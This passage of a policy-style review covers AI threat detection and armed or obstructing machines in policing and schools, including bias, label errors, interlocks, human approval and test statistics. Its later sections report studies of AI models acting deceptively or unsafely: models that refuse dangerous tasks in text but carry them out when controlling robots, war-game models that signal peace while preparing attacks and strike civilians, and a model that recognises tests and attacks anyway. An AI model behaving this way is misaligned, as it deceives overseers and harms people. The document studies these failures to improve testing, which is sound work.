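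Other developers pass suspicious images to a vision-language model that assesses the threat, as in *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026). These models still make many mistakes with police video. Princeton Engineering describes a test of 12 models on clips from 185 hours of public police footage. Students had noted whether an officer in the footage ran, drew a weapon, handcuffed someone or gave medical help. On one-minute clips, the best models were right about 77% of the time and the worst 11%. The test included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, which are no longer close to the best available.

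In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested newer systems on 27 British body-camera recordings totaling 118 minutes. Between 13.6% and 29.5% of the events the systems reported lacked clear support in the footage. These figures include duplicates and doubtful cases as well as inventions. Another AI model checked the events, but it agreed with human judges on 96 of 100 sample events. Recordings full of shouting were the hardest for every system, which is a bad sign for use in violent encounters. However, news outlets had published most of the footage, so the sample probably overrepresents dramatic incidents compared with ordinary police work.

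Mustafa and Husain also tested software that British police already use to identify seized knives from photographs. Its retrieval score (mean average precision) fell from 86.5% on moderately difficult pictures to 65.3% on hard ones, many of which came from real investigations. They did not check whether the match scores were calibrated.

### Race and perceived threat

No public study appears to have tested whether a model reports threats at different rates when only the person's race changes and the movement and object stay the same. Existing tests address this question indirectly.

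*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight vision-language models on 1,505 photographs of faces. The models were asked, among other things, whether the person posed a security threat and whether anything in the picture might justify police force. A photograph of a face doesn't contain enough information to answer those questions, so the right response was "cannot tell". Across all the legal questions, the models gave the right response 60% of the time on average. GPT-5.2 did best at 86.4%, and Llama 3.2 Vision scored 7%.

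The models' rates of unfavourable answers to the legal questions differed between racial groups by an average of 2.1 percentage points. This gap is small compared with how often the models judged people on no evidence. Khazaie and colleagues rightly warn that a small gap can still mean that one group gets several times as many unfavourable labels as another. In their most striking example, a model gave unfavourable labels in the medical questions to 0.9% of Black people and 0.1% of Asian people. But the figure for Asian people comes from 171 faces and six questions, so 0.1% is about one answer, and the nine-fold ratio could easily be due to chance. The study gives no confidence intervals. Its cropped photographs also show no hands, objects or movements, so it doesn't show how race affects a model's reading of someone pulling out a phone.

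*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) comes closer to changing only race, but uses text. Eleven language models judged the urgency of emergency calls that either described the suspect as a Black man or didn't mention race. The description made no clear difference in three of the five scenarios, including a stabbing in a park. It slightly raised the urgency rating of an English call about a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar. In the remaining scenario, most models rated the English call as less urgent with the description. This is some evidence against a uniform bias towards treating Black suspects as more dangerous, but the calls stated what the suspect was doing, while a blurred video leaves much more to interpretation.

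There is good reason to expect such a bias in models that learn from the internet. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examined a large public collection of captioned images used to train AI models. Black people appeared with crime-related words 51% more often than expected, and Middle Eastern people 206% more often. Only testing can show how much of this carries over to a model's judgement of a particular act.

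Researchers already have most of what they need to answer this question. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edited only the faces in real photographs and asked models which version of a person they would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. Researchers could edit pictures of people holding phones and guns in the same way, as long as they edited the hands too.

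### Labels that repeat officers' mistakes

A threat detector trained on police body-camera footage, with the officers' reactions as labels, would learn to predict what officers believed instead of what was true. A clip would count as a threat if the officer drew a gun or wrote in a report that the person seemed dangerous. A developer might want to use such labels because they are plentiful and easy to collect.

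Suppose that in one type of encounter, officers wrongly label 20% of harmless White people and 30% of harmless Black people as threats. A network that learned this pattern perfectly would score those encounters 0.2 and 0.3. Its expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero when measured against the officers' labels, although none of these people was dangerous. Temperature scaling and conformal prediction would not reveal the problem either, because both assume the labels are correct.

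Earlier sections described several possible sources of these errors. In Taylor's dispatch experiment, a mistaken report of a gun more than doubled the share of officers who shot the man with the phone. If a network were trained on those reactions without the radio messages, its data would contain nearly identical pictures with different labels, and it would learn an inflated average. Columbia News' *Racial Stereotypes Can Make Us See Weapons Where They Don’t Exist* reports a possible source of racial error. When people briefly saw a Black man's face before a tool, activity in their brains' object-processing regions shifted towards the pattern for weapons. They also took slightly longer to classify the tool correctly.

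Police records would give the correct label for only some of the clips. Officers who shoot or arrest someone usually find out what was in the person's hand. If they hold fire and the person walks away, they may never learn whether the dark object was a phone, so the developer would have to guess the label or drop the clip. Dropping these clips would remove many of the examples of harmless people that matter most for training the machine.

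A better label records what the object was, based on a search or on staged footage in which the developer supplied the object. Where people must judge from video, they should not know what the dispatcher said or what the officer did, and several should judge each clip independently. Mustafa and Husain instead had annotators correct events that two AI models had proposed, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the annotators towards the models' interpretations. Even careful annotators see the scene from the officer's point of view, because the camera is on the officer's chest.

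## Limits on a machine's actions and the role of human approval

A machine that can't reliably identify what someone is holding can still respond without force. It can watch, keep its distance, back away, shine a light, speak or block a doorway. If the object turns out to be a phone, the machine can switch off the light and move aside. The pain from pepper gel can't be undone, and a bullet may kill, so using either requires much stronger evidence.

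### Stronger evidence for more harmful actions

The threshold formula extends to several actions. Let *F*ₐ be the harm that action *a* does to a harmless person, and *e*ₐ the share of an attacker's harm, *M*, that it prevents. The machine usually has a milder action *b* available too, so the extra protection from *a* has to justify the extra harm. That happens when

$$p > \frac{F_a - F_b}{(F_a - F_b) + (e_a - e_b)\,M}.$$

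The table uses invented numbers. Killing a harmless person counts as a loss of 100, and so does the harm a real attacker would do. Harm to the attacker doesn't count.

| Action | Harm to a harmless person | Attacker's harm prevented | Threshold if the only alternative is watching | Threshold if the next-mildest action is available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light and voice | 0.5 | 30% | 2% | 2% |
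| Blocking the way | 2 | 50% | 4% | 7% |
| Pepper gel | 10 | 70% | 13% | 29% |
| Lethal shot | 100 | 90% | 53% | 82% |

The evidence threshold for a lethal shot is 53% for a machine that carries only a gun. Milder options raise it to 82%, because the gel would already prevent most of the harm.

Nobody has measured most of these quantities. Mild actions also carry risks, since a siren or a shouted order may frighten someone into a sudden movement.

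When the detector abstains, the machine has no usable estimate of *p* and should be limited to actions near the top of the table. A wide range of estimates should also restrict it. If the probability of a threat could be anywhere from 20% to 90%, a cautious design uses 20%, which permits blocking the way but not pepper gel. The machine will miss more real attackers this way than if it used the middle of the range.

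### Interlocks, expiring approvals and safe defaults

An interlock is a device that makes an action impossible until a condition is met, like the switch that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. On a drone that sprays pepper gel, a separate circuit could keep the valve shut unless a second camera had a clear view of the person's hands, nobody else was in the path of the spray, and an operator was pressing a button. An officer who keeps a gun's muzzle low has a weak version of this safeguard, because the officer has to raise the gun before firing.

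The interlock needs its own sensor, its own power supply and software that the main computer can't change. If the main detector and the interlock each fail once in 1,000 encounters and their failures are unrelated, they fail together once in a million encounters. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as glare that affects both cameras, they fail together about once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. A second network trained on the same pictures would therefore make a poor interlock.

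An interlock blocks an action until a required check is done, so people cannot simply ignore it as they can a warning. On 28 February 2026 an American cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran. It killed more than 170 people, most of them children, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. According to Sgourdou (2026) in HuffPost Greece, CNN later reported that US military personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in a database. An interlock would have blocked any strike that relied on an out-of-date entry until someone had checked it.

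Approvals should expire because the evidence behind them goes out of date. An operator who approves pepper gel has judged one person at one moment. The approval should lapse after a few seconds, or immediately if the person drops the object, someone else steps in the way, or the camera loses track of the person. Otherwise the machine might mistake another student in a similar jacket for the person the operator judged, and apply the approval to them. But if approvals expire too quickly, operators will have to renew them constantly and may start pressing the button out of habit.

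If the radio link fails, the machine should treat the silence as a refusal. It would need a continuous signal from the operator to use force and would stop when the signal stopped. A machine designed to go ahead unless someone objects would continue after the link broke, because the operator could no longer object. The machine should also check that its sensor data is current, since a frozen camera can keep showing a clear picture of something that happened ten seconds ago. The safe way to stop depends on the machine. A drone can't switch itself off above a crowd, so it should stop using force, move away from people and land.

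This default has a price. An attacker who jams the link can disarm the machine.

### Cancelling an alert everywhere

At Kenwood High School, 15 people received the alert, and the principal missed its cancellation. If each recipient has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation, the chance that all 15 notice is only 46%. The simplest improvement is to send unconfirmed alerts to fewer people.

Each alert should also have a number and a list of every person and device that received it. A cancellation should go to the whole list and replace the original message, so nobody can open the picture without seeing that reviewers have rejected it. Drones and door locks should check the alert's status before each action. People should have to acknowledge the cancellation, and a dispatcher should call anyone who doesn't. Anyone who phones the police about a cancelled alert should have to give its number,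 so the dispatcher can see that it is no longer active. People with new evidence could still open a new alert.

Suppose a camera flags a student holding a phone near the hip. In the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, about 1 in 100 such alerts was real, which is below every threshold in the table, so the system may only watch. It turns a second camera towards the student and sends the alert to two reviewers. One of them mistakes the phone for a pistol and confirms the alert.

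In that illustration, about 1 in 6 confirmed alerts was real. A drone may now approach, light the scene and speak, but its gel valve stays shut. The dispatcher sends a police car to wait around the corner. She or he tells the officers that a camera raised the alert and that most such alerts are false. The drone broadcasts a request for the student to hold up the object. The second reviewer sees a phone and cancels the alert. The message on the officers' screen changes, the drone leaves, and the dispatcher radios the one officer who hasn't acknowledged the update. If the drone had lost its link, it would have flown away without using force.

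The same steps would give a real gunman extra time, so the reviewers need to be fast.

### Whether a person in the loop secures restraint

Human authorisation, a rule that a named person must approve each use of force, is the most familiar safeguard. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, show how it can work when software flags an unarmed person as a threat and a human watches the video, sees no weapon and goes no further. They also explain that it can fail because the approver may not understand the system, may be too slow to intervene, or may rely too much on the machine's advice (automation bias).

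*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured that tendency in two experiments, with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which mark it had had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

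When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first and from 65% to 41% in the second. Participants had some reason to defer. They were only about 55% confident in their own answers, never learned who had been right, and in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. An operator looking at a blurred video could easily be in the same position. But the participants were not a military sample, and they could no longer see the evidence, whereas a drone operator can usually look again.

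People resist wrong advice better when they can check it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets and 702 young civilians to identify aircraft from their wings and tails, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. Participants then received advice and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where all the identifying features were available, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

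Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the gap. Skill at the task may also matter, since cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right and civilians got 52%. The analysis accounted for these scores, but five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, the figure includes people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change.

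Human judgement can also remove restraint that a machine would have provided. Kahn and colleagues point out that the Vincennes's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. A person's approval should therefore be an additional condition for using force and should not let the operator override an interlock.

An approver also applies the threshold for evidence that the organisation has set. Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets suggested by Lavender, a system that searched databases of suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. If commanders accept weak evidence, even a careful reviewer who follows the rules will approve weak cases.

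Some people do treat machine advice with caution. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral choices, no participant who had a robot adviser described following it blindly. But these were written accounts of moral reasoning, and people may be more sceptical of a computer's moral advice than of its reports of what it detects.

### Approval under time pressure

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled military decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Arms Control Association says that officers supposedly review every target in the Iran war but have less and less time to do so.

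*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) tested fast decisions in virtual reality. Seventeen people viewed objects on the ground from a drone's perspective in poor light and had 2.5 seconds to say whether each was a target. A coloured sight showed whether an AI had classified the object as a target. One version of the AI responded instantly and was right 78% of the time, while the other took about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

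| | Instant AI | Slower AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87% | 90% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50% | 61% |
| People's overall accuracy (calculated) | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 78% | 90% |

The calculated row weights the first two rows by how often each AI was right. The human decision barely improved the results with the instant AI and made them slightly worse with the slower one. Because the slower AI was also more reliable, the experiment can't show whether its delay helped.

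Extra approvers may not solve the problem. Baker and colleagues combined the participants' answers into simulated teams of eight. When the instant AI was wrong, these teams were right only 74% of the time, because the same suggestion had misled many of their members. With the slower AI, they were right 100% of the time.

Other evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement at a rate of about 7%. A time limit didn't make this more common, but the experts relied more on the advice and made larger errors. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) summarises earlier experiments suggesting that hurried people stick with whatever came first, either the machine's advice or their own view. Higher stakes may also make people defer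 more to wrong AI advice, although *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found only a trend in that direction.

A sensible approval screen would therefore ask the operator what is in the person's hand before showing the machine's answer. *AI Watchdog (2026)* reports that measures of this kind reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such measures failed to reduce bias in psychiatric judgements of violence risk, the closest of these tasks to judging a threat. In *Adjust for Trust (2025)*, a forced ten-second pause improved decisions when people's trust in the AI was high. A reviewer deciding whether to send police to a quiet school can wait ten seconds, but that may be far too long once someone is shooting.

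### Showing the machine's doubt to the operator

Another proposal is to show the operator how uncertain the machine is. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested this with 36 soldiers and analysed data from 29. A simulated soldier walked towards the participant from 50 or 75 metres away, wearing a friendly camouflage pattern, an enemy one or a blend of the two. The participant had to classify the soldier as friendly or enemy while also watching nearby windows for a civilian.

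In one condition, the headset drew a plain box around the figure. In the others, it added either a bar or a row of ten dots that filled as the estimated threat rose. The displays updated ten times a second, and the estimates became more accurate as the figure got closer.

Neither display changed the overall error rate. But soldiers who saw only the box were cautious about saying "enemy" when the camouflage was unblended, and the displays removed that caution for distant figures.

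| Display, for distant figures in unblended camouflage | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain box | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

The soldiers seem to have relied on the displays most when the figure was far away, which is also when the estimates were least accurate. In the nearer scenes, they stayed cautious whichever display they saw.

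The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval for the plain box runs from 6% to 34% and for the dots from 20% to 47%. The published interval for the bar is a misprint, since it doesn't include 39%. Gardony and colleagues also didn't directly test the displays against each other, and a coding error made the response times unusable. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to rely on a display alone. An interlock can prevent the use of force when the estimate is too uncertain to justify it, however the operator reads the dots.

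### Robots that obstruct a school shooter

If human approval is slow and unreliable, a machine might do better with actions that don't need it. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg and Wagner (2025) tested whether robots could slow an attack without injuring the attacker. They analysed data from 150 men, with an average age of 23.5, who played the gunman in a virtual copy of Columbine High School. Each had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as possible.

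One robot on each floor tried to interfere. "Aggressive" robots raced to where a model predicted the gunman would be five seconds later, while "passive" ones followed five metres behind. Some used a siren and flashing lights, and some added puffs of smoke. Each group had 30 participants.

| Robots | Average number of victims |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.2 |
| Aggressive, no extra distraction | 32.1 |
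| Aggressive, siren and lights | 29.2 |
| Passive, siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |
| Aggressive, siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |

The most effective robots reduced the number of victims by 46.6%. That difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the combined effect of all the robots did not (*p* = 0.057). Smoke made the clearest difference. The siren and lights had no detectable effect, and neither did the aggressive approach once the robot had smoke.

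The simulation favoured the robots. They had the gunman's location and no sensor errors or real-world delays. Gunmen had no chance to learn from earlier attacks how to ignore or destroy the robots. The simulated students followed a script, so the study doesn't show whether smoke would keep real students from finding an exit. Smoke might also block the view of the cameras that locate the gunman. The paper is inconsistent about whether the group without robots came from an earlier study. If it did, participants were not randomly assigned to face a robot, and other differences between the studies could explain part of the reduction.

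Every participant played a gunman, so the study measures only how much harm robots might prevent, not how often they would chase a harmless student or get in a police officer's way.

### When holding costs lives

Supporters of armed machines object that holding fire isn't a safe default during an attack. In McClurg and Wagner's study, participants shot someone about every 8.5 seconds when there were no robots. At that rate, if the person in view was the gunman, about 1.2 more people would be shot during a ten-second wait for approval.

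Suppose that a lethal shot would certainly stop the gunman, that a mistaken one would kill one harmless person, and that waiting would settle who the person was. If each victim is counted as a death, a ten-second wait would be expected to save more lives than it lost only if the chance that this person is the gunman is below about 46%. For a two-second wait, the threshold is 81%.

A machine in an emergency mode should not lower its standard of evidence for identifying an attacker just because someone has pressed a panic button. Even during an attack, in a school with 1,700 students and one gunman, a person picked at random has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the gunman. Gunshots nearby and a clear view of a rifle can raise that chance close to certainty, although the person with the rifle may be a police officer.

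While a person decides about harmful force, the machine can still lock doors, block a corridor and show the police where to go.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | If the link fails | Delay before harmful force | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person approves each harmful action | The machine holds | Seconds or more | The approver may accept a wrong suggestion |
| The machine acts unless a person objects | It may carry on | Little or none | The objection may come too late |
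| The machine decides alone, within interlocks | It carries on | Little or none | Nobody corrects a mistaken identification |
| The machine has only non-harmful actions | It can keep obstructing | It never uses harmful force | The attacker may ignore or destroy it |

For schools and ordinary policing, the strongest case is for a machine limited to non-harmful actions. Its mistakes usually do little harm, so it can act on weaker evidence and without waiting for approval. However, someone else still has to stop the attacker, and the evidence that obstruction saves lives comes from one idealised simulation. "Non-harmful" also needs a strict definition. Smoke, the most effective distraction in that simulation, could hide an exit or harm someone with asthma, so the machine should need stronger evidence to release smoke than to sound a siren.

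If a machine carries pepper gel, a human operator should approve each use, and the interlocks should still apply after approval. Because operators' attention is limited, the system should request approval rarely and show the operator the person's hands before the score.

The strongest case for letting a machine use lethal force alone is a gunman firing at people in plain view while the link is down. An exception written for exactly that situation would also leave the machine able to kill without human approval on every other day, and the machine would have to recognise the situation correctly each time. Ordinary days vastly outnumber attacks, so even a tiny rate of mistakes could kill more people than the exception saved.

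## Testing whether a machine holds back when it should

A machine that meets thousands of harmless people for every attacker must almost never mistake a harmless person for an attacker, and such a low error rate is hard to measure. Testers can borrow most of their method from the studies of police officers, but they need more trials. Even the Milwaukee study, with about 19,400 trials, was too small to show that an error happens less than once in 10,000 encounters.

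### Matched scenes

A tester could film the man outside the shop repeatedly, changing one thing at a time. He holds a phone or a gun, he is Black or White, and he is calm or antagonistic. The machine first receives a report of a gun, a report of a phone or no report. That makes 24 versions. If the machine reacts differently to two versions that differ only in the man's race, the cause is either race or chance.

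Changing only one thing between test scenes is surprisingly hard. In the alley scene that Pleskac and colleagues filmed in Milwaukee, the calm unarmed man took a wallet from his back pocket. The antagonistic one ran about twenty feet, put a hand behind his back, yelled "Don't Shoot!" and pulled out a phone, so the object and the movement changed along with the man's manner. In scenes made to test a machine, the same actor should make the same movement with each object, and several actors should play each part.

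The test needs to vary the prior warning separately from race. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac point to Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with a toy gun whom Cleveland police killed in 2014. Information about a gun may have affected the officer's decision regardless of the boy's race. In experiments, information from a dispatcher removed racial bias from decisions to shoot. A test that always included a warning might therefore miss a bias that appears when the machine has only the picture.

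Testers should also include more groups than the two in most police studies. *VIGNETTE* (2025) checked how accurately three vision-language models identified who was in a picture and what the person was doing. Accuracy was generally higher for socially dominant groups and low for Sikh people even when they wore turbans.

Extra questions can help locate the error when a machine misreads a scene. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) asks a model whether a picture shows a sport at all, then whether the women are playing it, then whether they are playing a different sport that also appears. For the man with the phone, the questions would be whether there is a phone, whether he is holding it, and whether he is holding a gun. If a model answers all three correctly and still raises an alarm, the radio message is a likely cause.

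Testers should first check their own analysis. Pleskac and colleagues created artificial results with a known race effect in either the start point or the drift rate, and confirmed that their method attributed it to the correct one. Testers of a machine could likewise plant a bias in artificial results and check that their analysis finds it.

### Scores that inaction cannot pass

A machine that never acts raises no false alarms. It is also perfectly calibrated if it gives every scene the same probability, equal to the base rate, and it has no response times to average. A test should therefore set separate pass marks for false alarms, misses, speed and calibration, and require the machine to meet all four.

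If testers average the response time only over scenes in which the machine acted, a machine can improve its score by skipping the hard ones. They should instead measure the share of scenes with an armed person in which it responded correctly within a deadline, counting any lack of response as a failure. Using force before the object is visible should count as a mistake even if the object turns out to be a gun.

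Another approach assigns a penalty to each error and adds up the penalties. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) built a gate that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The penalty is 20 points for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. Asking about an unsafe instruction is penalized 2 points, because a person who insists may get the robot to do it. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot minimizes its expected penalty by acting when the probability that the instruction is clear exceeds 18/19, refusing when it is below 2/5, and asking in between.

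This score did detect inaction. A simpler gate, which relied on ten repeated answers from a language model, carried out none of the clear instructions in two of six model set-ups. With those two set-ups, it lost 0.49 points per instruction on an outside benchmark, while the full gate lost 0.13 and 0.09.

An average penalty depends on the mix of cases. If 99% of the test instructions were unsafe, a robot that refused everything would score almost perfectly. The average can help compare two machines that have both met the separate pass marks, but it shouldn't replace those marks.

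### How many clean trials are enough

Derner's full gate carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in its tests. That is less reassuring than it sounds. If a machine makes a mistake in a proportion *p* of harmless scenes, the chance that it gets through *n* independent scenes without one is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

The chance of *n* trials without an error falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, where *p* is the true error rate. After *n* clean trials, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 142 clean trials, the limit is about 2%, or 1 in 47. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, all with harmless people. A limit on misses requires separate trials with guns.

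A single mistake raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would then need about 47,000 trials. A machine also has to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the maximum allowed, it will still make at least one mistake in 63% of 30,000-trial tests. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000.

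That gives developers a reason to repeat a failed test without reporting the failure. A machine that errs exactly once in 10,000 scenes has a 5% chance of passing each test and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. Developers should have to register every test in advance and publish all the results.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeats of one scene are not. If glare on a phone fools the machine once, it will probably do so again. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. With *m* repeats of each scene and a correlation of ρ between repeats, it is

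$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of trials by *D* gives roughly the equivalent number of independent trials. The table shows this calculation for 30,000 clean trials, made up of 300 scenes with 100 repeats each.

| Correlation within a scene | Design effect | Independent trials they are worth | Approximate limit on the error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .05 | 5.95 | 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
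| .19 | 19.8 | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| .38 | 38.6 | 780 | 1 in 260 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

The second row uses the Milwaukee estimate for decisions to shoot, and the first and third rows use the ends of its interval. The last row describes software that always gives the same answer to the same video, so 99 of every 100 repeats add no information.

These limits are approximate. The correlation of .19 comes from officers who made many mistakes, on a statistical scale suited to yes-or-no decisions, and a machine's rare errors may cluster differently. The formula also describes the precision of an average, not what a tester can conclude from seeing no errors. Still, more repeats would clearly help little. Even endless repeats of 300 scenes would give the equivalent of fewer than 1,600 independent trials. With ten repeats per scene, the tester would need about 8,100 scenes to match 30,000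 independent trials.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 380,560 answers from eight language models to 151 scenarios, and sensibly treats the scenario as the unit of analysis.

### A fair human benchmark

A machine that makes mistakes could still do better than people, depending on which people it is compared with. If it shot the man with the phone 45% of the time, it would make that mistake less often than the officers in Taylor's muzzle experiment who started by aiming (64%), but more often than those who held the gun low (30%). The fair comparison is with the best procedure a department could realistically adopt, since departments can also reduce mistakes without buying a machine.

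The officers should see the same scenes as the machine, hear the same warnings and have the same amount of time to respond. CU Boulder's *Psychologists explore cops’ decision to shoot* (2021) reported that mental load can erase the benefit of practice, so the officers should also face the distractions of a real call. Without them, officers may perform better than they would on the street. But simulator studies use far more scenes that call for shooting than scenes that don't, which may lead officers to expect to shoot and make them perform worse.

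Field records avoid both problems, and some, such as those that Worrall, Bishopp and colleagues analysed, include incidents in which officers drew their guns without firing. But mistaken shootings are too rare for a direct comparison. The Canadian force in Baldwin's study had about one shooting per 130,000 incidents. If one in seven of those shootings were a threat perception failure, as in the Los Angeles count, there would be about one such failure per 910,000 incidents. A machine would need roughly 2.7 million incidents without a mistaken shooting to show that it does at least as well.

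Testers will have to compare machines with officers on difficult scenes, where both make enough mistakes to measure. Even then, a machine that only ties with officers shouldn't pass, because some officers fire to save their own lives, which a machine never needs to do.

### Stated judgements and actual conduct

Asking a language model what it would do takes much less work than staging scenes. But in ambiguous cases, people's ratings of how threatening someone looks are poor predictors of whether they will shoot that person, and the gap between what models say and what they do can be much wider.

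*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five dangerous instructions, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup. When a user asked in text how to do these things, the models refused 73% of the time. When the models controlled a simulated robot's grippers using camera images, they refused 19% of the time. Six of the models also controlled a physical robot the same way, and they refused in 18% of 612 trials. One of the six, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every text request but never refused on the physical robot.

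Missing information doesn't explain why models refuse dangerous tasks in text but not when they control a robot. When asked only to describe what they would do as a robot, the models refused to put a lithium power bank into water in 68 of 70 samples. When given the same list of objects and control of the grippers, they never refused. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 physical trials and tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21. The reverse pattern may also occur. Two Claude models never refused the text request to stab a doll, the instruction that models controlling a robot refused most often.

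These trials are weaker evidence than their number suggests because of the design effect: there were only five scenes, with one wording each. They also measured whether a model refuses a harmful order, not whether it mistakes a phone for a gun. They are still good evidence against certifying a machine on its written answers. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (2026) had experts and other models grade three models' answers to 75 questions drawn from Korean police manuals. Such a test can show that a model doesn't know the correct procedure, but a model that does may not follow it when flying a drone.

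In Sun and colleagues' transcripts, only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after the robot had begun the task, and in 11 of those the warning sign was already legible in the first image. Models seem to check for danger once, at the start. Testers should therefore also include scenes that change halfway through, with the man dropping the object or a child walking into the line of fire, and record whether the machine stops.

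The study also partly supports using simulation to run large numbers of trials. When models controlled the grippers, refusal rates were nearly the same in simulation and on the physical robot. Models controlling individual joints refused 31% of simulated trials and 41% of physical ones, partly because one model treated a real toaster as possibly plugged in. Running some trials on a physical robot would reveal such differences.

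### Language models in simulated conflicts

Several studies have asked language models to make military decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models acting as nations in 90 simulated crises, and all three chose civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90. The models also came to tolerate more harm to civilians, and the average score for expected casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Newer models have replaced all three, but the increase is a good reason to test long encounters as well as single decisions.

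In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. On each turn, a model announced its intended action and separately chose its actual one, so Payne could measure the difference. The models sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack, and none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

Deadlines changed the results a great deal. Claude won all its games against rivals without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75%. Each model played only 12 games against rivals, so the percentages are rough. But one model that seemed passive without a deadline became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. A machine that holds back in a test without time pressure may therefore behave differently when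 it has two seconds to act.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to choose among five levels of escalation in a crisis. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Gemini was the most likely to choose no escalation, at 58%, and also the most likely to use nuclear weapons, at 1.9%. Its average level of escalation would not show this combination, and rare extreme answers matter most when a machine is armed.

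The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked each question five times, with the options in a different order each time, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Testers therefore need some repeats to see how much a model varies, though repeats can't replace new scenes.

None of these simulations has a correct answer the way a scene with a phone does. They show how readily models choose force when a written scenario describes the threat, so they can't measure whether models misperceive threats.

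### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Sun and colleagues expect this to increase refusals. If so, their robots would refuse even less in ordinary use. But a model might take less care if it decides that no real people are present. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's October report on a cybersecurity test, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked even where it said, when asked, that real people would be harmed.

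A simple gun detector can learn to recognize test conditions without reasoning about tests. If every armed actor walks down the same corridor with the same replica, the detector may learn to associate the corridor with guns.

Testers could mix staged recordings with real ones and ask the model which are which. If it guesses no better than chance, it has little opportunity to behave differently in a test. This check is imperfect, because what the model says about recognising a test may not match how it acts. A stronger check is to compare its decisions in staged scenes with its decisions during ordinary police work.

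### Silent operation and staged trials

In silent operation, the machine monitors real encounters alongside human officers but can't act. It records the probability it assigned, the action it would have taken and the time. Nobody at the scene sees these records, since an officer who saw the machine's output might defer to it. Silent operation is the only stage of testing with the real base rate, real weather and people who aren't playing a role.

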